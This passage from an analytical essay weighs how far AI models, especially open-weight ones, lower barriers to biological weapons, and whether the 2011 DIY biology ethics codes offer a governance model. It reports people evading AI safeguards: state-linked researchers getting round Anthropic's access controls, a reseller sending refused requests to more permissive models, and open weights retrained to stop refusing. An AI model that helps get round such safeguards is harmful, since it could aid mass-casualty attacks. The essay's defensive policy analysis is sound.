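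Ben Ouagrham-Gormley offers the strongest answer. Like Jefferson and colleagues, she stresses that teams hold some tacit knowledge collectively. She adds that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and that some of it is built into how an organization works. In her main example, the Soviet anthrax program, a factory in Kazakhstan had detailed instructions and samples from the institute that designed the weapon. It still took five years to produce the weapon, including three spent adapting the process to local conditions, and succeeded only after the designers came to help. She argues that each later stage of making a weapon needs different skills, and that an assessment covering only the first stage will exaggerate the threat.

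This argument is persuasive about weapons on a military scale, but less so about a small attack, which doesn't require a factory and which Jefferson and colleagues themselves regarded as a real risk. She also argues that novices cannot recognize errors in a model's advice, as the Active Site notebooks confirm, but this offers less protection as the errors become rarer. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people in an improvised laboratory would often be unaware of what they didn't know, so their cultures could fail for weeks without their understanding why. Better advice may not remove this problem. The novices in the trial kept cells alive in a professional laboratory, where much less can go wrong unnoticed.

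On balance, tacit knowledge still seems to be a serious barrier to making a mass-casualty weapon, but a much less dependable barrier to the early laboratory stages.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Unlike trials, which measure what people can do with a model, a developer's records can show what some people try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. All involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. Some were studying how to make viruses more dangerous or better at evading immunity, and others worked on toxins. Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. It took the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked researchers evading its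 controls.

Specialists read the cases differently. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers." In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was not possible to determine whether the research was related to a weapons program. Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better, since a scientist in a blocked country has an ordinary reason to want the best tools.

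None of the five looks like a garage bioterrorist, which is mildly reassuring about amateurs. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and they all come from its own closed models, so they don't show how many amateurs are trying. In one case, a platform that resold access to Claude took the requests Claude refused and sent them to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic did not say whether those models had open weights. Strong safeguards on one model do less good when another capable model will answer the same request.

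### Where the two cases differ and where they match

Unlike a published protocol or a kit, a model can adapt its guidance to each user. It answers follow-up questions, and 60% of the participants with access to models in the Active Site trial uploaded images for analysis. The guidance was often bad in 2025, but models improve every year. A long record without attacks is therefore less useful for forecasting than it would be for a technology that stayed the same.

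Developers of open-weight models also have less control over access. A community lab can expel a member, and a company can stop selling a kit, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone with modest technical skill can then retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer also cannot see what people ask the model. Anthropic discovered its five cases because the conversations passed through its service. The FBI could visit a community lab, but it has no equivalent way to keep in touch with people who run a model on their own computers.

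How much extra risk this creates depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If it is that easy to get from closed models, opening the weights adds less risk than it first appears to. The difference in risk should grow as safeguards improve, and Anthropic has put stronger ones on its recent models. The company also reports that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire dangerous biological abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells closed models, but the claim is plausible.

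The physical side has changed much less. Someone with an excellent AI tutor still needs somewhere to work, equipment, biological materials and the intention to hurt people. Gene synthesis screening applies to customers whether they learned from a model or a textbook. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were still more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

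### A five-step illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a model could matter even if it helped with only part of the work. Like Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain, it treats the steps as independent.

| Attacker | Chance at each of five steps | Chance of completing all five | Chance if a model improves two steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.002 (two steps rise to 0.5) | about 6 times |
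| Trained biologist | 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.138 (two steps rise to 0.8) | about 1.8 times |

The novice becomes about six times as likely to succeed, although three of the five steps are as hard as before. A model can therefore make a difference even when laboratory work and materials are still needed. But the novice still fails 998 times in 1,000. The trained biologist's chance of success rises by about 6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 for the novice, although the relative increase is smaller.

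The calculation does not show that open-weight models have raised anyone's chances by these amounts. The 4.16 from the computer-based study measures accuracy on test questions, so it can't be used as the increase in the last column. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the people who succeed at one task tend to be those who would succeed at the next, with or without help. If models multiplied success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, they would multiply overall success nearly sixfold. But Hong and colleagues estimated an effect of only 1.32 on completing all three core tasks, again with a wide interval.

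The table also leaves out how many people try. The history of DIY biology doesn't show that number, because the record would look the same whether nobody had tried or a few people had tried and failed unnoticed. A sixfold improvement in the odds would change very little if nobody was trying, but it could change a good deal if some people were failing at steps that a model can now help with.

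## The 2011 codes of ethics as a model for open-weight AI communities

DIY biologists drew up two codes of ethics in 2011, before any of them was known to have caused serious harm. The codes had little force of their own, and the practical restraints came mostly from community labs, whose directors could turn people away and decide which materials came in. Developers of open-weight models might also hope to write rules before serious harm occurs, but they have comparable control over a model only until they release it.

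### How DIYbio.org drafted the codes

DIYbio.org wanted norms in place before many people took up the hobby. Its *Safety* page cites the ethical codes of ham radio operators, amateur rocketeers and other hobbyists as precedents. The Wilson Center joined as a partner, with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Jason Bobe and the Wilson Center's Todd Kuiken convened the meetings. Kuiken later wrote in Scientific American that they expected rules to work only if the groups developed and agreed on them together.

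The first congress met at the London School of Economics in May 2011, with participants from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland. In July, people from six North American groups met in San Francisco. They came from Boston, Brooklyn, Houston, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Codes*, DIYbio.org's account of the drafting. Each congress produced a short list of principles, most of them one sentence long.

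| Principle | European code | North American code |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge, data and results | Share ideas, knowledge and data |
| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | "Adopt safe practices" |
| Open access | Promote citizen science and decentralized access | The same |
| Education | Teach the public about biotechnology's "benefits and implications" | Engage the public about its "possibilities" |
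| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "must" be used only peacefully | Biotechnology "should" be used only peacefully |
| In one code only | Modesty, community, respect, responsibility, accountability | Environment, tinkering |

The wording of the two codes is so similar that the San Francisco participants probably worked from the London draft, which would make their changes deliberate. They softened "must" to "should", moved open access to the top of the list, and moved safety from second place to fourth.

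DIYbio.org's leaders had intended to produce one code, according to *DIY-Bio* (Keulartz and van den Belt, 2016). The paper summarizes a 2014 comparison of the drafts by Eggleson, who called the North American code "a much weaker ethical framework", mainly because it left out community, responsibility and accountability. She also read its use of "should" as making peaceful use optional. Keulartz and van den Belt connect the differences between the codes to a wider contrast between an American movement drawn to business and personal enhancement and a European one more interested in community building. European groups also needed a license for genetic engineering, while American groups did not.

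The choice between "must" and "should" probably made little practical difference, because neither code sets a penalty. The European code makes people accountable for upholding it, but no one was assigned to check. Nobody has formally revised either text since 2011, according to DIYbio.org's *DIYbio Code of Ethics*, which invites readers to adapt them.

Hobbyists wrote new documents instead. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes an ethics document that an international summit of community biologists adopted in 2019. It has 12 principles in the form of questions, such as "How will we hold each other accountable?" A year later, a group of biosafety leaders from the movement published a 260-page safety handbook. Its advice is far more useful to a novice than "Adopt safe practices". For example, it recommends that every lab appoint someone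 to screen projects and find outside experts to consult.

### The rules of community labs

Community labs had their own rules. At Genspace, directors assessed each new member and project for safety, and took difficult cases to a committee of professors and biosafety officers. Grushkin and colleagues report that directors at most labs also had to approve the chemicals and biological materials that members bought, brought in or took away. At BioCurious in California, everyone who wanted to do lab work had to attend a safety orientation, whatever their education. According to Jefferson and colleagues, a committee there could approve, change or reject experiments with organisms that were not on an approved list. BioCurious also banned members from injecting people or taking genetically modified material out of the lab.

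A director could enforce these rules by refusing a project or banning a member, but the rules applied only inside the lab. In the 2013 survey of hobbyists, 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of experiments from one place to another. Eight of the 212 respondents disposed of their waste at university laboratories, which may not have given permission.

In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center launched a free service for people without a lab committee. *Ask a Biosafety Expert* describes how anyone could send in a question, which a panel of volunteer biosafety professionals discussed before publishing an answer. The panel often knew little about the questioner's workspace, even though "context matters a lot", as the closure notice put it. The service was the part of the system best suited to people working alone, and it depended on grants as well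 as volunteers. Mehlman and colleagues write that it ended because of the cost of liability insurance.

### The FBI and the hobbyists' views on oversight

The movement had some help from the FBI in governing itself. Agents had raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals, according to Mehlman and colleagues, but from 2009 the bureau instead sent observers to hobbyists' meetings. In 2011 and 2012, agents and prominent hobbyists met at conferences lasting several days. Grushkin and colleagues considered these meetings essential. Lab members learned whom to call about suspicious activity, and agents learned enough about ordinary hobby work to recognize a false alarm.

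Some hobbyists remained wary. In 2010 Bobe joked that 30% of the people on the movement's mailing list were spammers and the rest were law enforcement. *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (Bobe, 2014) offered labs a poster and magnet advertising the biosafety service. According to a copy of the thread, forum member Marc Juul appreciated the service but worried that it was not anonymous and was "potentially setting people up for a visit from the authorities". The reply was that people could ask a question without giving contact details. If people with risky projects shared Juul's worry, the service would have missed those who most needed its advice.

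In the 2013 survey, 75% of respondents opposed additional government oversight at present, but only 57% opposed it for the future. Among the 43% who accepted future oversight, some wanted hobbyists to follow the same rules as university and company labs, some preferred to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people, and others thought oversight should depend on the technology. One respondent would have accepted new rules if it became possible to synthesize the poliovirus genome at home. Many hobbyists apparently thought self-governance suited the biology of 2013 but did not consider it a permanent right.

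Canada's version is more cooperative. Its public health agency gives DIY biologists guidance and helps them meet one another, then relies largely on the groups to regulate themselves. *Make your own laboratory* reports that members are full of praise for the agency's approach. They are not neutral judges, since the system leaves them mostly alone, but their goodwill matters because hobbyists are more likely to report problems to an agency they trust.

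### Who had agreed to the codes

The codes also lacked the consent of some biohackers they were said to cover. In July 2013, Bobe welcomed a research report that recognized the codes. Another forum member, Bryan Bishop, complained that people kept misrepresenting them as applying to all biohackers, and asked how "delegates" could represent unaffiliated individuals. A third member wondered whether it was "kind of like a fraud" for strangers to claim to represent him. Bobe (2013), in *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*, conceded that "participants" would have been a better word.

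Bishop was right about this. The people in London and San Francisco came mostly from organized groups, and nobody elected them to speak for the thousands of others who had joined the message board or worked at home. The codes also competed with other statements of principle. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* recounts that Meredith Patterson's 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto* called on biohackers to take responsibility for their research but rejected the precautionary principle as "a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers". Someone could follow Patterson's manifesto in good faith and see no reason to follow either code.

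Josiah Zayner's home gene-editing kits brought disagreement over the 2011 codes into the open. In March 2016, Kuiken wrote in Scientific American that Zayner's fundraising campaign was worrying because it "does not seem to comply with the DIYbio.org code of conduct", citing a video that showed samples stored beside food. The next day, a member called Pieter replied in *Governance*, a thread that Koeng (2016) had started on the movement's forum. Pieter thought Zayner's company embodied DIY biology better than "a code-of-conduct from 2011" did. Kuiken had written that rules work only if people agree on them together, and Pieter answered that after five years "together" no longer included everybody.

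The episode exposed both weaknesses of the codes, though one reply doesn't show what the whole forum thought. Keeping samples next to food is bad laboratory practice, but "Adopt safe practices" is too vague to settle an argument with someone who thinks his practices are safe. Even if everyone had agreed that Zayner had broken the code, DIYbio.org could only have criticized him. The formal response came from outside the movement, after Zayner publicly injected himself in 2017. California passed a law in 2019 requiring a warning label on gene therapy kits, although Mehlman and colleagues cite a report that no product on sale fit the law's definition.

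### Whether the codes changed anyone's behavior

Nobody seems to have measured whether the codes changed what hobbyists did. The 2013 survey came two years after the codes, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with. 73% of respondents favored openness about their work, choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. That fits the codes' principle of transparency, but the movement got its enthusiasm for openness from open-source software long before the congresses. According to Kuiken, Genspace recruited its outside advisory board in December 2011, five months after its members took part in the San Francisco congress. The congress may have prompted this, or Genspace, which had opened only a year before, may have wanted expert advice anyway.

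The best defense of the codes is that they were part of a wider culture. Kuiken argued that hobbyists had thought about safety in advance, while professional scientists debated the H5N1 bird flu experiments only once journals were reviewing the papers. He admitted that community norms would do little to stop a rogue individual, but pointed out that such a person could just as easily work in a university or government laboratory. Sundaram (2021), in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories*, argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to overlook how much self-regulation and oversight these labs already have. Sundaram also asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether regulation necessarily makes practice safer.

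Those are fair questions, especially since the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked at a government laboratory. But they are a better argument for the labs' daily rules than for the codes, because a list of principles cannot provide oversight the way a director does by inspecting what members bring in.

Mehlman and colleagues also judged self-governance adequate for the time being. They found no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs and shared the worry that regulation would drive experimenters underground. But few labs had any duty to report lapses to outsiders, so the lack of reports is only moderately reassuring. They acknowledged that the community's strongest formal sanction was exclusion from labs and events, which may not deter someone working alone. None of the similar hobbies they examined, including ham radio, amateur rocketry and drones, relies entirely on self-regulation.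 In ham radio, volunteers write and administer the licensing exams, but a federal agency oversees the system.

### Applying the model to open weights

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that open-weight developers copy the DIYbio codes. The nearest link is a table in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024), which lists DIY biology among the ways citizens take part in governing AI-enabled biology. The table concerns biologists who use models, not the people who release them. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) comes closer to self-governance among developers. Its example is EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective that held long public discussions about ethics and safety while training and releasing a language model similar to GPT-3. These discussions resemble the transparency both DIYbio codes called for, but they don't bind people who later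 download the model.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed successfully, some of them for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies her work to AI, stresses the difference between a commons, which a bounded community governs by its own rules, and open access, where anyone can take what they like. A community lab is a commons in this sense, with members, rules and a locked door. The group that builds an open-weight model can be one too, but once the weights are on the internet, they are much closer to open access.

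| What a community lab can do | Closest counterpart for an open-weight model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vet new members and their projects | A license that restricts use | Nobody reviews what each user plans to do |
| Notice suspicious work at the next bench | Public discussion among developers | Users can run the model in private |
| Control materials | Remove dangerous material from training data | Users can add data later |
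| Ban a member | Withdraw the license | The user still has a working copy |
| Dispose of a dangerous sample | None | Nobody can recall the copies |

Licenses have one advantage over the DIYbio codes: a company can go to court over a violation. Meta's license for its Llama models requires users to follow a policy that prohibits weapons development, among other things. A business with assets and a reputation has good reason to comply, but other users have less. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this use was unauthorized, but it could not take the model back.

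Scientists who use AI to design proteins tried something closer to the 2011 codes. In March 2024, more than 90 of them signed voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy made-to-order DNA only from companies that screen their orders. That promise is much more specific than "Adopt safe practices". The commitments apply only to people who sign them, which avoids Bishop's objection, but someone planning harm has no reason to sign.

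Control of materials carries over better because a developer can exercise it before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. That sacrifice was more than the DIYbio codes demanded of anyone, but it was one company's decision about its own product, and no community had set a limit that the model had to meet.

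Removing material may work better in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialized. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study involving EleutherAI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from models' training data. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on such text, and their general abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question. The models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the best open-weight models of 2026.

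Even a reliable filter would help only if nearly every developer of a capable model used it. When Genspace turned people away, they still had to find another laboratory, and the other labs nearby probably had similar rules. Someone who dislikes the restrictions on one open-weight model can download another within minutes. Self-governance is therefore only about as strong as the standards of the least careful developer whose model is good enough for the task. Since relatively few organizations can afford to train such models, an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among thousands of hobbyists. But they compete with one another, and a developer that doesn't filter out dangerous material may score higher than one that does.
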